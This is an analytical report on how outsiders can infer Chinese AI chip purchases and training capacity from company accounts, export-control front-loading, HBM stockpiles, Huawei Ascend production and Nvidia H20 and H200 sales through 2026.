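Capital spending can include equipment that has not been installed. Depreciation, the charge for the declining value of equipment, normally begins when a server is ready for use, so it is a better sign of installation. But a $3.5 billion cluster written off evenly over five years would add $175 million a quarter to depreciation, which is easy to miss in the accounts of a company that spends billions on equipment every quarter.

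Server makers can provide earlier warning because some customers pay before delivery. The server maker records this money as a contract liability until it ships the goods. If contract liabilities and inventory rise together at a Chinese server maker, it is probably assembling a large order. However, the closing balance can understate how much customers have paid in advance. Nvidia held $2.8 billion of customer advances at the end of July 2026, but it had received $15.6 billion over the previous six months and had already counted $13.0 billion of advances as revenue. If a customer pays for and receives an order within one quarter, the payment does not appear in the closing balance.

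### Incentives

Nvidia benefits when investors believe that demand is strong and lasting. Shareholders allege that it misled them in 2017 and 2018 about how much cryptocurrency mining was adding to demand for its GPUs. A US court certified their lawsuit as a class action in March 2026 but has not decided whether the allegation is true. Nvidia's sales figures didn't show what buyers wanted the chips for, and outside analysts face the same problem. Nvidia also has to persuade American regulators that it controls its sales to China, so it has little reason to publicise large Chinese customers.

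Tencent has its own reasons to be selective about what it discloses. Its claim to have enough chips in reserve reassured investors when it couldn't buy enough new ones, and blaming American rules for a late model is easier than admitting to technical trouble. Praising Chinese chips also serves the Chinese government's interests. Tencent's spending totals are more trustworthy than its explanations, because auditors check the annual accounts and a false total would be hard to sustain.

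The companies that must publish accounts may not be the ones that matter most. ByteDance, one of about ten Chinese companies that the US government approved to buy H200s, is privately owned, as is DeepSeek. Military programmes and state laboratories have no investors to report to.

### Items that could reveal one dominant buyer

American accounting rules require a company to disclose when a customer provides at least 10% of its revenue, but not to name the customer. In the October 2026 quarter, Nvidia had three such direct customers, which provided 14%, 11% and 11% of its revenue, according to Libnanews' *Nvidia* (2026). Some or all of them could be server makers buying for many users.

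The rule has also become less sensitive as Nvidia has grown. In the quarter to April 2024, the threshold was $2.6 billion, enough for about 74,000 accelerators at $35,000 each. By October 2026 it was $11.6 billion, enough for 330,000 at the same price. A buyer could now equip a cluster of 100,000 accelerators in one quarter and account for only 3% of Nvidia's revenue.

Unpaid bills may reveal a large project sooner. Nvidia gives some customers between 90 days and a year to pay for big data-centre builds. In July 2026, one direct customer owed 22% of the money due to Nvidia, although no customer had provided more than 16% of that quarter's revenue. Long payment terms for one large build could explain the difference, but so could a delivery late in the quarter.

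Changes in a supplier's reporting occasionally reveal a single buyer's purchases by accident. During the July 2026 quarter, Nvidia moved one unnamed company from its category for AI clouds, industry and enterprises to its category for the largest internet companies, and revised its past figures. Subtracting the revised figures from those in Nvidia's earlier table gives the company's purchases: $4.7 billion in the quarter to April 2025, $0.3 billion in the quarter to July, about $4.8 billion in the quarter to October and $5.2 billion in the quarter to April 2026. Such large, uneven purchases would fit a company that equips one big site at a time. However, outsiders could not calculate the April 2025 figure until about 16 months later.

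Financial guarantees are the most revealing disclosures because they can name both a user and a site. In August 2026 Nvidia agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion of lease and power payments for a campus in Ohio where OpenAI will be the tenant. The planned computing equipment will draw about 4.25 gigawatts, enough for about 2 million accelerators at 2 kilowatts each, including each one's share of the server. The first phase should open in Nvidia's 2029 financial year. Even this disclosure does not show whether OpenAI will use the campus for training or inference.

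A listed landlord, lender or server maker could similarly reveal a Chinese developer's cluster if it had to disclose a contract large enough to affect its own finances. A state buyer could avoid even this disclosure by splitting its orders among several private companies.

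## Buying ahead of controls on chips and memory, 2022 to 2024

Companies that expect a restriction on chips often buy them early, which is called front-loading. News of the rule leaks, buyers order more than they currently need, and imports peak shortly before the rule applies. Purchases then fall because buyers have a stock to draw on. According to CSIS, Huawei acquired several years' supply of critical American chips before the United States tightened controls on it in 2020. An analyst who saw only the peak in imports could mistake it for preparation for a very large training run.

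### The repayment test

Front-loading moves purchases from one period to another, so buyers should "repay" the excess by purchasing less afterwards. To test for it, an analyst estimates what buyers would normally have purchased, measures the excess before the rule, and compares it with any later shortfall:

*share repaid = (normal − actual purchases after the rule) ÷ (actual − normal purchases before the rule)*

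Suppose a country's companies normally buy 10,000 accelerators a month, and the government announces a new import duty. They buy 18,000 a month for the three months before the duty applies, an excess of 24,000. If they then buy 6,000 a month for six months before returning to 10,000, the shortfall cancels the excess, and they needed no more chips than usual. If they instead return to 10,000 immediately, they probably had a use for the 24,000 extra chips, though the test can't show what it was.

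The number of chips counted as excess depends heavily on the estimate of normal purchases. If purchases grow by about 8% a month, in line with worldwide additions of computing capacity, a country that bought 10,000 chips a month would be buying 15,900 six months later without any new rule. An analyst who assumed purchases would stay at 10,000 would count 5,900 of those as excess. The same mistake could later hide a drop in purchases after the early buying, because purchases can fall well below the trend and still be above 10,000 a month.

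A ban spoils the test because legal purchases fall to zero whatever the buyers' motive was. In the example, the shortfall would reach 24,000 chips in less than two and a half months and 120,000 after a year, whether the companies had stored the extra chips for later or started using them all immediately.

Some purchases also move to other countries after a ban. CSIS notes that Nvidia's revenue from Singapore rose from less than $1 billion in the last quarter of 2022 to nearly $8 billion in the third quarter of 2024. At the time, Nvidia reported revenue by billing location, so the increase doesn't show where the chips went. Any that reached China would be missing from a count of the country's legal purchases.

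### Nvidia chips before the 2022 and 2023 rules

*Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) reports that Chinese companies stepped up their stockpiling of chips such as the A100 once it became clear that they would lose access. The paper gives no quantities, so it can't be used to measure the extra buying.

There is some evidence that Chinese developers kept using A100s long after the October 2022 rule. In its documentation for HunyuanDiT, an image-generating model released in May 2024, Tencent says it ran experiments on A100s. Tencent could have bought these before the rule, but Gupta and colleagues describe Chinese companies acquiring restricted chips illegally and renting them through cloud services. A company's use of A100s in 2024 therefore doesn't show when or how it obtained them.

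Nvidia responded to the 2022 rule with the A800 and H800, which it sold in China until the October 2023 rule covered them too. The research firm SemiAnalysis says Chinese companies acquired "hundreds of thousands" of the two models. The A800 performs calculations as fast as the A100, so it counts as about 0.32 of an H100, while the H800 counts as one. Because the SemiAnalysis figure doesn't separate the two models, a total of 200,000 chips could represent anything from 63,000 to 200,000 H100-equivalents.

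The figure also does not separate orders from deliveries, and the 2023 rule would have blocked any H800s that Nvidia had not yet shipped, unless the US government granted a licence.

Purchases of the A800 and H800 partly solve the problem with bans, because Chinese companies could still buy these chips after the 2022 rule. If the companies had stored a year's supply of A100s, they would have had less reason to buy so many of the new models in 2023. Their large purchases suggest that the stockpile was small compared with what they wanted. But they wanted more chips after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the month after the rule, so a stock that had looked generous in October could have seemed far too small by the following spring.

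After the 2023 rule, Nvidia offered Chinese customers the H20. According to CSIS, Nvidia at one point expected to sell more than a million H20s in China in 2024, for $12 billion, but it reportedly stopped taking new orders that August. An analyst who tracked only the A800 and H800 would have seen legal purchases collapse after the rule, even though Chinese companies were still buying Nvidia chips in large numbers.

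### Samsung's memory in 2024

Stockpiling of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is better documented. In February 2024, shortly after American commentators suggested restricting HBM, the Chinese memory maker CXMT reportedly began buying equipment to make it. Reuters reported in late July that the next US controls were likely to cover HBM.

*Chinese firms stockpile high-end Samsung chips as they await new US curbs* (Yang, Potkin and Freifeld, 2024) reported on 6 August that Huawei, Baidu and several start-ups were stockpiling Samsung's high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The companies had been buying more since early that year. China accounted for about 30% of Samsung's HBM revenue in the first half of 2024, according to one of the article's three sources. Samsung declined to comment.

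The 30% figure is hard to interpret without the number of stacks or China's share in earlier years. Samsung was having trouble selling HBM to Western accelerator makers, which would have raised China's share even if Chinese purchases had stayed the same. Some of the memory may not have been for AI, since the buyers included satellite manufacturers.

A general shortage of HBM is a less convincing explanation for the buying. Supplies were tight for HBM3E, the newest type, but Chinese companies mostly wanted HBM2E, which was two generations older.

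Samsung sent 7 million stacks of HBM to China between the announcement of the HBM controls on 2 December 2024 and the compliance deadline of 31 December, according to *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a SemiAnalysis report (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025). The report estimates that Samsung supplied 11.4 million stacks directly in all, and that other suppliers and routes brought the total to 13 million.

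If Samsung had shipped its other 4.4 million stacks evenly over the first eleven months of 2024, it would have shipped 400,000 a month, and December's shipments would have been more than 17 times that. A jump that large in December is hard to explain except by the deadline. The timing is good evidence of front-loading, even though a later drop in shipments couldn't confirm it, because the ban would have caused a drop anyway.

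The size of the stockpile is less certain. Seven million stacks in 29 days comes to about 240,000 a day, so Samsung had probably made many of them in advance. Epoch AI also starts from 13 million stacks, but it may have taken that number from SemiAnalysis, so the agreement between them is only weak confirmation.

Analysts also disagree about which memory the rule banned. The rule restricts HBM that transfers more than 3.3 gigabytes per second per square millimetre of stack area. CSIS takes this to include HBM2E, while Patel and colleagues say that only more advanced types are restricted. According to CSIS, buyers of the older, permitted memory are not allowed to use it in AI chips, so the disagreement matters little for Huawei's accelerators.

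### From stacks to accelerators

An analyst can convert a memory stockpile into a maximum number of accelerators:

*maximum accelerators = stacks × share reaching the designer × packaging yield ÷ stacks per accelerator*

The packaging yield is the fraction of chips that work after the manufacturer has joined the processor and its memory. The number of memory stacks depends on the chip model. Huawei's main accelerator in 2025, the Ascend 910C, uses eight, according to AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory*. Epoch AI's figures of 128 gigabytes of memory for the 910C and 16 gigabytes for each stockpiled stack also give eight.

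1. Thirteen million stacks divided by eight would be enough for about 1.6 million 910Cs, which is also Patel and colleagues' figure.
2. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei received 80% of the stacks, or 10.4 million. This lowers the maximum to 1.3 million.
3. At Epoch AI's assumed packaging yield of 80%, about 1.04 million of those chips would work.

The older Ascend 910B has only 64 gigabytes, in four stacks, so the same memory could supply twice as many 910Bs as 910Cs. The newer 950DT also has room for four stacks, but even its smaller version needs 24 gigabytes in each, so the stockpiled 16-gigabyte stacks don't suit it. Huawei is likely to put what remains into 910Cs.

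Confusing a stack with one of the memory dies inside it can produce a large error. AI Frontiers estimates that Chinese manufacturers could make about 7 million HBM "dies" in 2026, enough for 600,000 accelerators at a 70% yield. The 600,000 figure follows only if the 7 million units are stacks. If they were dies, with eight in each stack, they would be enough for only about 77,000 accelerators.

Patel and colleagues expected China to run out of foreign HBM by the end of 2025. A year later, Epoch AI estimated that Huawei had entered 2026 with enough for another 280,000 910Cs. The next table applies Epoch AI's assumptions about Huawei's share and packaging yield to both sets of production figures. It counts any chip in Patel and colleagues' figures that was not a 910C as a 910B.

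| | Patel and colleagues | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Period of production | 2024 and 2025 | Late 2024 and 2025 |
| 910Bs made | 659,000 | 300,000 |
| 910Cs made | 653,000 | 610,000 |
| Stacks used | 9.8 million | 7.6 million |
| Stacks left, out of 10.4 million | 0.6 million | 2.8 million |
| Further 910Cs possible | About 60,000 | 280,000 |

Most of the difference comes from the 910Bs that Huawei made earlier in 2024. If these used memory from the 13 million stacks, the stockpile was almost gone by the end of 2025, but if they used memory that Huawei already had, it could last well into 2026. Huawei judged that it had enough HBM for a full year of production, according to CSIS as cited by TrendForce. That fits well with Patel and colleagues' figures, which imply that Huawei had about 13 months' supply at the start of 2025.

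Smuggling made the stockpile last longer. The US rule doesn't cover HBM that is permanently attached to a processor, which is why Nvidia could keep selling the H20. According to Patel and colleagues, two Samsung distributors, CoAsia and Faraday, supplied China with HBM attached to non-working chips. Workers in China then removed the memory from the products, which the manufacturer had deliberately put together loosely, according to Notebookcheck. Patel and colleagues believed that this particular trade had ended by September 2025, but *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) cites a report in The Information that smugglers were again using decoy processors in 2026.

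Epoch AI estimates that smuggling in 2025 supplied enough memory for about 150,000 910Cs, but calls this figure highly speculative. The estimate assumes that the two distributors' revenue above its usual level came from smuggled memory sold at $15 per gigabyte. At $45 per gigabyte, the same revenue would correspond to enough memory for only 50,000 chips.

### Why memory limits Huawei's output

The supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) currently limits how many accelerators Huawei can make. According to Patel and colleagues, Huawei had obtained more than 2.9 million processor dies from TSMC in violation of US controls, enough for about 1.45 million 910Cs at two dies each. SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, could produce millions more dies. Patel and colleagues estimated that Huawei could have made over 5 million 910Cs in 2026 with enough memory, but they expected at most about 300,000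 with Chinese memory alone.

China's requests in trade talks with Washington support the same conclusion. Patel and colleagues report that Chinese officials asked the United States to relax its controls on HBM, but did not ask for more access to TSMC or for advanced chipmaking tools.

Epoch AI's median estimate is that Huawei will produce 1.5 million accelerators in 2026, nearly twice as many as in 2025:

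| Accelerator | Source of memory | Units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory that is probably not HBM | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Samsung stockpile, which lasted longer because of smuggling in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese-made HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

Together they amount to 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4% of the 23 million Epoch AI expects from Nvidia. The Wall Street Journal has also reported that Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million units, which supports the total but not the split between types of memory.

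Half of these accelerators probably contain no HBM, so the shortage limits what Huawei's chips can do as well as how many it can make. The 950PR reads its memory at 1.6 terabytes per second, compared with 4 for the 950DT. Huawei designed the 950PR for processing users' prompts during inference, which depends less on memory speed. An order for 950PRs therefore suggests that the buyer wants to serve users.

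The figure for Chinese-made HBM may be too high. Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026) reports that no Chinese manufacturer can yet produce HBM in volume. According to The Standard's *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*, CXMT plans to start making HBM3E even though only 20% to 30% of its output is usable, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix. Epoch AI assumes five months between the start of memory production and a finished accelerator, so HBM3E that CXMT starts making in late 2026 wouldn't be in finished Huawei chips until 2027. Unless CXMT was already making an older type in quantity, most of the 240,000 units are in doubt. Excluding all of them would lower Huawei's total to 1.26 million.

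Prices and sales terms also suggest that the stockpile is running out. Chinese chipmakers have increasingly turned to unofficial suppliers, where HBM can cost several times more, and Huawei and three Chinese rivals have raised accelerator prices by 20% to 50%, according to The Standard. Stan relays reports that Huawei has told some customers to find their own HBM. Worldwide demand is part of the cause, however. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, used over 90% of the world's HBM by value in 2025.

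Chinese memory makers are expanding quickly, but from a very low level of output. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei used only Chinese HBM, its output of computing power could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. If Huawei also obtained ten times as much smuggled HBM as domestic HBM in 2028, its output would still be only about 11% of Nvidia's. Epoch AI considers smuggling on that scale implausible because it would cost more than $40 billion.

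### What a memory stockpile reveals

A memory stockpile shows that a country is preparing to make accelerators, possibly long before it makes them. Huawei could have put a memory stack that Samsung shipped in December 2024 into a 910C within months, or kept it until late 2026. The customer would then have needed more time to install the chip. Because of such delays, Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* records memory in the quarter when designers use it, rather than the quarter when they sell the finished chips.

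The stockpile is almost no evidence of how customers will use the accelerators. Any designer that expected to lose its supply of HBM would have bought ahead, whether its customers wanted to train models or run them. If Huawei had a 95% chance of stockpiling when a Chinese developer was planning an exceptionally large run, and a 90% chance when none was, the stockpile would raise the estimated probability of such a run from 10% to only 10.5%.

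Huawei's chips have also been difficult to train on. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips but could not complete a run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia chips. Memory bought for Ascend chips in 2024 was therefore weak evidence of a large training run in 2025, although such purchases could become better evidence as Huawei's software improves.

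The stockpile is more useful for forecasting supply. An analyst who knew its size in January 2025 could have calculated that it was enough for at most about a million 910Cs, and that Huawei would need another source of memory within about two years.

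## Chinese orders for Nvidia's H20 after DeepSeek

In early 2025, while Huawei was drawing on its memory stockpile, Chinese companies tried to buy more than a million H20s, the accelerator Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. DeepSeek had just released a popular AI model, and Washington was about to restrict the chip. Outsiders could therefore explain the orders by demand for running the model or by stockpiling before the restrictions, without assuming a very large training run.

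### From DeepSeek's release to the licence requirement

In January 2025 the Chinese start-up DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that anyone could download and run on their own chips. Investors heard that DeepSeek had built it with cheaper, less capable chips than its American rivals used, and worried that big technology companies would buy fewer advanced chips. Nvidia lost around $600 billion of market value, according to *Nvidia gets a boost from China's DeepSeek ahead of earnings* (Nolan, 2025).

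Reuters reported in February that Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance had significantly increased their H20 orders. Its sources attributed the increase mainly to DeepSeek, although Reuters had reported in January that American officials were considering curbs on the H20. According to Nolan's summary of the February report, smaller firms in healthcare and education were also adopting servers with DeepSeek's models.

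By March there were signs of a shortage. Reuters' *Exclusive-China's H3C warns of Nvidia AI chip shortage amid surging demand* described a client notice attributed to H3C, one of China's largest server makers. According to the notice, H3C had almost run out of H20s and expected new shipments by mid-April, but supply after 20 April was uncertain, and H3C would give priority to stable, long-term customers with more profitable orders. After Reuters published the story, H3C said that neither the company nor any of its departments had issued the notice.

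H3C's denial makes the notice weak evidence, but the same article includes a separate account from an AI server distributor who was told that chips would be available, then learned that they had already been sold to other buyers at higher prices. This account supports the claim of a shortage whether or not the notice was genuine.

On 2 April The Information reported that ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and other Chinese companies had ordered at least $16 billion of H20s in the first three months of the year. It cited two people with direct knowledge of the transactions. Nvidia's sales of all products in China were $17 billion in its entire previous financial year.

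A week later, the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the H20 to China. Nvidia (2025) disclosed that the requirement also covered any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. Officials said the requirement addressed the risk of the chips ending up in a Chinese supercomputer. The controls of 2022 to 2024 had given buyers a few weeks to take delivery, but this one gave them no time.

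### A slow processor with fast memory

The H20 performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, about 15% of the H100's 989 trillion. The October 2023 rule forced Nvidia to limit the chip's arithmetic speed but not its links to other chips, which are as fast as the H100's.

| | H20 | H100 |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit operations per second | 148 trillion | 989 trillion |
| Memory | 96 gigabytes | 80 gigabytes |
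| Memory bandwidth | 4.0 terabytes per second | 3.35 terabytes per second |
| Links to other chips in the server | 900 gigabytes per second | 900 gigabytes per second |

The extra memory is useful for running R1. The model has 671 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and at one byte each they take up 671 gigabytes. A server with eight H20s has 768 gigabytes of memory, so it can hold the whole model. A server with eight H100s has only 640 gigabytes, so running R1 would require a second server or a compressed version.

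The H20's higher memory bandwidth than the H100's also helps. If a smaller model takes up 70 gigabytes and the chip reads all of it to produce each token, the H20 can generate about 57 tokens a second for a single user and the H100 about 48.

An operator can serve several users with each reading of the parameters, but every additional user requires more arithmetic. Ignoring the memory each conversation uses, the H100 overtakes the H20 at about 44 simultaneous requests. With this model, the H20 can produce at most about 2,100 tokens a second, compared with about 14,000 for the H100. The H20 is therefore good at inference for modest numbers of simultaneous users, but much less suited to a busy, well-organised service. Training processes thousands of tokens with each reading of the parameters, so the H20's slow arithmetic limits it most of the time.

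### Orders, sales and lost sales

Dollar figures for the H20 are easier to convert into chip counts than most, because Nvidia reported H20 revenue separately and the chip's price is fairly well known. The next table assumes $12,000 per chip and counts each H20 as 0.15 of an H100.

| What the figure covers | Value | H20s | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders, January to March 2025 | At least $16 billion | 1.3 million | 200,000 |
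| Sales, 27 January to 9 April 2025 | $4.6 billion | 380,000 | 57,000 |
| Blocked shipments, 9 to 27 April 2025 | $2.5 billion | 210,000 | 31,000 |
| Sales lost in the quarter to 27 July 2025 | $8.0 billion | 670,000 | 100,000 |

Epoch AI uses a price range of $10,000 to $13,000 per H20 sold in 2025, which would put the orders at 1.2 million to 1.6 million chips. The order value may also include other server equipment, which would lower the number of chips.

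The $16 billion is the value of the chips customers ordered between January and March, whenever they expected delivery. The $4.6 billion is the value of the chips Nvidia delivered in the financial quarter that began on 27 January, before the licence requirement stopped deliveries on 9 April. Some of those chips may have been ordered in 2024. The figures therefore don't show that Chinese companies received $16 billion of chips, or that they wanted only $4.6 billion.

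Nvidia's own figures come close to the reported total. In Nvidia's *Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), the chief financial officer, Colette Kress, gave the three sales figures in the table, which add up to $15.1 billion, and mentioned further orders for later periods without giving their value. But the $8 billion may include orders that customers had not yet placed, because Kress at one point described it as orders Nvidia "would have had".

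Nvidia had apparently made many of the chips already. Of its $4.5 billion H20 charge, $1.9 billion was for inventory and $2.6 billion was for obligations to suppliers (Nvidia, 2025). The next quarter, it sold about $650 million of H20s to a customer outside China and released $180 million that it had set aside for H20 inventory (Nvidia, 2025). If the $180 million was the full cost of those chips, they had cost Nvidia about 28% of their selling price. At that ratio, the $1.9 billion of inventory would have sold for $6.9 billion, which is about 570,000 chips. The estimate is rough because some of the inventory was probably unfinished, but few suppliers would build so many chips for a single market unless they took the orders seriously.

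The buyers had paid Nvidia little in advance. At the end of April, Nvidia held $287 million of advance payments from all its customers worldwide, less than 3% of the $10.5 billion in blocked and lost sales. Chinese companies may have paid deposits to server makers instead.

During the surge in H20 orders, Chinese customers were due to receive around one and a half times their usual share of Nvidia's output. Epoch AI estimates that the H20 made up about 13% of Nvidia's revenue from AI computing hardware between February 2024 and April 2025, and its share in the quarter of the surge was also about 13%. If Nvidia had shipped the blocked $2.5 billion as well, the share would have been about 19%. Adding the lost $8 billion to the following quarter's revenue also gives about 19%. This is a large increase, but much smaller than the increase in orders, which reached $16 billion in three months, almost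 four times the rate of the previous year's $17 billion in Chinese sales.

The blocked shipments also suggest that deliveries were about to speed up. Nvidia sold an average of $64 million of H20s a day before 9 April and would have had to ship about $130 million a day to deliver the remaining $2.5 billion by 27 April. The faster pace is consistent with the disputed H3C notice, which mentioned new shipments by mid-April, but it does not show who wrote the notice.

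### The reopening

The US government began issuing H20 licences in July 2025, but Nvidia had shipped nothing under them by 27 August, according to Nvidia's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025). American officials had said they expected the government to receive 15% of the revenue from licensed sales, but they had not published a regulation requiring it. Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, said the company could ship $2 billion to $5 billion of H20s in the quarter to October if geopolitical issues eased. That would have been about 170,000 to 420,000 chips.

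Sales that quarter came to only $50 million, according to TrendForce, or roughly 4,000 chips. In The Motley Fool's *Nvidia Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript, November 19, 2025 (NVDA)* (2025), Kress says large orders never came because of geopolitical issues and growing competition in China. In August, Beijing had begun pressing companies to stop buying Nvidia chips.

Chinese companies had received less than a third of the H20s they ordered in early 2025, so an analyst who saw only the sales figures could have wrongly concluded that Chinese demand for computing power had collapsed. The companies may have replaced some of the missing chips with Chinese ones or with computing power rented abroad, or decided that the H20 was no longer good enough. But a fall from at least $16 billion of orders to $50 million of sales within a few months is difficult to explain without Beijing's pressure.

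### Demand to run DeepSeek's models

The orders were probably a response to both the demand for inference that DeepSeek had created and the fear of losing access to the H20. Both arose in January 2025, so the timing of the orders doesn't show how much each contributed.

Several facts suggest that demand for inference drove the H20 orders. Reuters' sources gave it as the main cause in February, before anyone knew when a restriction would come. Hospitals and schools had no reason to train very large models, but many had a use for one they could download and run. The H20 also suited R1 unusually well, but this is weaker evidence than it first seems, because the H20 was the most powerful Nvidia chip that Chinese companies could legally buy, and they might have ordered it for almost any purpose.

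Reasoning models also increased inference per user. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said on the May call that such models need hundreds to thousands of times more tokens per task than earlier ones. Huang had a commercial interest in saying so, but R1 did produce long chains of reasoning before its answers.

Current use can't explain Chinese orders for 1.3 million H20s. Microsoft processed over 100 trillion tokens in the first quarter of 2025, five times as many as a year earlier, according to Nvidia. DeepSeek's R1 uses about 37 billion of its parameters for each token, which takes about 74 billion operations. If each of Microsoft's tokens had required that many, about 16,000 H20s could have processed them all, assuming each chip achieved 20% of its rated 8-bit speed. At 5%, Microsoft would have needed 64,000, less than a twentieth of the number ordered.

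Buyers must therefore have been preparing for growth, running other AI services on the same chips, or ordering more than they needed. By late 2026, users of Tencent's WorkBuddy alone were consuming as many tokens in a day as Microsoft had processed in those three months. A company that foresaw even part of this growth in early 2025 could have justified a very large order without planning to train a new model.

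### Buying ahead of the ban

Fear of a ban helps explain why companies placed these orders in a single quarter instead of spreading them over a year or two. By 2025 Chinese buyers had lost access first to the A100 and H100, then to the A800 and H800. Buyers who read in January that the H20 might be next had good reason to order early.

The published reports are less clear about the motive for the orders than they may appear. The Information says that companies placed them "ahead of a potential U.S. ban", which may describe only their timing. MT Newswires' *Chinese Companies Ordered $16 Billion of Nvidia Chips in First 3 Months* (2025), a summary of that report, says companies ordered the chips to get ahead of the ban. Reuters (2025) covered the same story but pointed to demand for DeepSeek's models. Both MT Newswires and Reuters relay The Information's report, so the three are not independent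 evidence of motive.

The shortage could also have inflated the orders, because buyers who expect to receive only part of what they request have a reason to request more. A company that wanted 10,000 chips might also have ordered the full amount from several server makers, planning to accept the first delivery and cancel the rest. Nvidia might not have known that these orders were for the same customer. No public evidence shows how common such duplicate orders were. The low advance payments are consistent with them, but Nvidia's large inventory suggests that it expected to sell most of the chips.

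The April licence requirement, like any ban, made it impossible to tell from later sales whether buyers had been stockpiling. The July licences offered an unusual second chance to find out, because buyers could in principle have returned to the market. Another $10 billion of H20 orders would have been strong evidence that they had a use for the chips they missed in April. If they had stayed away without any pressure from Beijing, many of the spring orders would have looked precautionary. But Beijing's intervention meant that sales would be low whether or not buyers had a use for more chips.

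### A large training run

The H20 is an expensive way to buy training compute. To match the rated speed of 100,000 H100s, a developer would need about 670,000 H20s. These would cost about $8 billion at $12,000 each, compared with $2.5 billion for the H100s at $25,000 each. If each chip broke down once every five years, one of the 670,000 would fail about every four minutes. A Chinese developer that wanted a single very large training run would probably have looked first for H100s, smuggled or rented abroad.

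The H20 can still be used for training, and its fast links let many chips work together on a single model. At 40% utilisation, about 46,000 H20s could match the estimated training compute of GPT-4 in 90 days. That is 12% of the H20s Nvidia delivered in early 2025, so one of the large buyers could have done such a run and still used most of its new chips for other work.

A run on the scale of xAI's Grok-3 would have been much harder. All 380,000 delivered H20s, running in one developer's cluster for nine months at 40% utilisation, could have performed about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, slightly more than the estimate for Grok-3. But those chips went to competing companies. A buyer with a third of them could have performed at most about 1.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP under the same conditions, less than two-fifths of the Grok-3 estimate.

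These limits apply only to the new chips. Analysts cited by Nolan estimate that Nvidia shipped about 1 million H20s in 2024, or 150,000 H100-equivalents. A company that received a third of the deliveries in each year would have gained more than twice as much H20 computing power in 2024 as in 2025. A developer planning a large run in spring 2025 may therefore have had most of the necessary chips before the surge began, in which case the surge would have been a poor guide to when the run started.

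Training is a more plausible reason for the H20 orders than the chip's arithmetic speed suggests, because much of the work in reinforcement learning is inference, which suits the H20's memory. DeepSeek had used reinforcement learning extensively to create R1, which gave rivals a reason to imitate it. A company could buy H20s to run R1 for its customers during the day and to generate attempts at problems for training its own next model at night. It might not have decided how to divide the chips between these uses when it ordered them.

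The US government's stated concern about supercomputers adds little support for this explanation. Nellis and Freifeld quote a group that believed the machine DeepSeek used to train V3, an earlier model, probably breached US restrictions on supercomputers. This helps explain why officials worried about training, but the machine predated the 2025 orders. The government based the licence requirement on what the H20 could do, and Nvidia mentioned no specific Chinese project when it disclosed the requirement.

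### Orders directed by Beijing

The public evidence looks more like ordinary competition for a scarce product than buying organised by the Chinese government, which we would expect to show signs of coordination such as a common buyer, state funding or a list of priority users. Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance compete in cloud services and AI applications, and each had its own reason to order. The distributor quoted by Reuters lost chips to customers who paid more. If the H3C notice was genuine, the company proposed to allocate chips according to profit, which also suggests that the purchases were not centrally directed.

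In August, Beijing discouraged companies from buying the H20. It would have had less reason to do this if it had secretly organised the spring orders, especially as most of those chips had never arrived. But it could have changed its mind once Chinese accelerators improved or once it began to distrust American ones. The episode also shows that Beijing can influence what nominally independent companies buy. An analyst should therefore not assume that a private company's purchase is free of government direction, even though there is no good evidence that the government directed the spring orders.

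The government could also have directed how the chips were used without directing their purchase. For example, after the chips were delivered, it might have asked several companies to reserve part of their capacity for a national project. Such a request would not appear in the order figures.

### Evidence that would have changed the judgement

The reports name three large companies as buyers but don't give their shares, which would have been the most useful additional information about the orders. If one company had received 80% of the 380,000 delivered chips, it would have gained about 46,000 H100-equivalents, and its largest possible nine-month run would have been close to the Grok-3 estimate. That would have made a single very large run more plausible, especially if the company had few users to serve. Such a run would have been less likely if the three had divided the chips evenly.

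Delivery addresses could have shown whether the H20s were for one cluster or many data centres. Tens of thousands arriving at one new site, with the switches and cables to connect them, would have been evidence of training. Shipments to dozens of cities would have been evidence of inference, which benefits from being near its users.

Evidence of idle chips would have favoured front-loading. If Tencent's or Alibaba's H20s had still been in warehouses six months after delivery, the companies had probably bought them mainly because they expected a ban. A fall in H20 rental prices in the summer of 2025 would also have suggested front-loading, since owners with spare chips would have tried to rent them out. Steady or rising rental prices would have suggested that buyers were using their chips.

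Records of how companies used the chips would have been even better evidence. A developer's technical report might state that it trained a model on tens of thousands of H20s, or a cloud company might publish the number of tokens its H20s processed. Neither would have given much warning, because companies usually publish such figures after the work is done. A written instruction to buy H20s, or a state loan tied to buying them, would have been stronger evidence of central direction than the size of the orders.

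## The H200 chips held in Hong Kong in 2026

In November 2026 about 600,000 of Nvidia's H200 accelerators were in Hong Kong, and Beijing was keeping most of them out of mainland China. In a single cluster running for 90 days at 40% utilisation, they could have performed about 1.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP, four times the estimated training compute of xAI's Grok-3. The large internet companies that had received H200s on the mainland had only about 10,000 each, enough to perform about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP on the same assumptions, or one and a half times the estimated training compute of GPT-4. The H200 suits large training runs much better than the H20 did, so the main limit on these companies was how many chips they could get across the border.

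### From licence to delivery

In December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell H200s to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the proceeds. The government takes its share as a tariff when the chips enter the United States on their way to China, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

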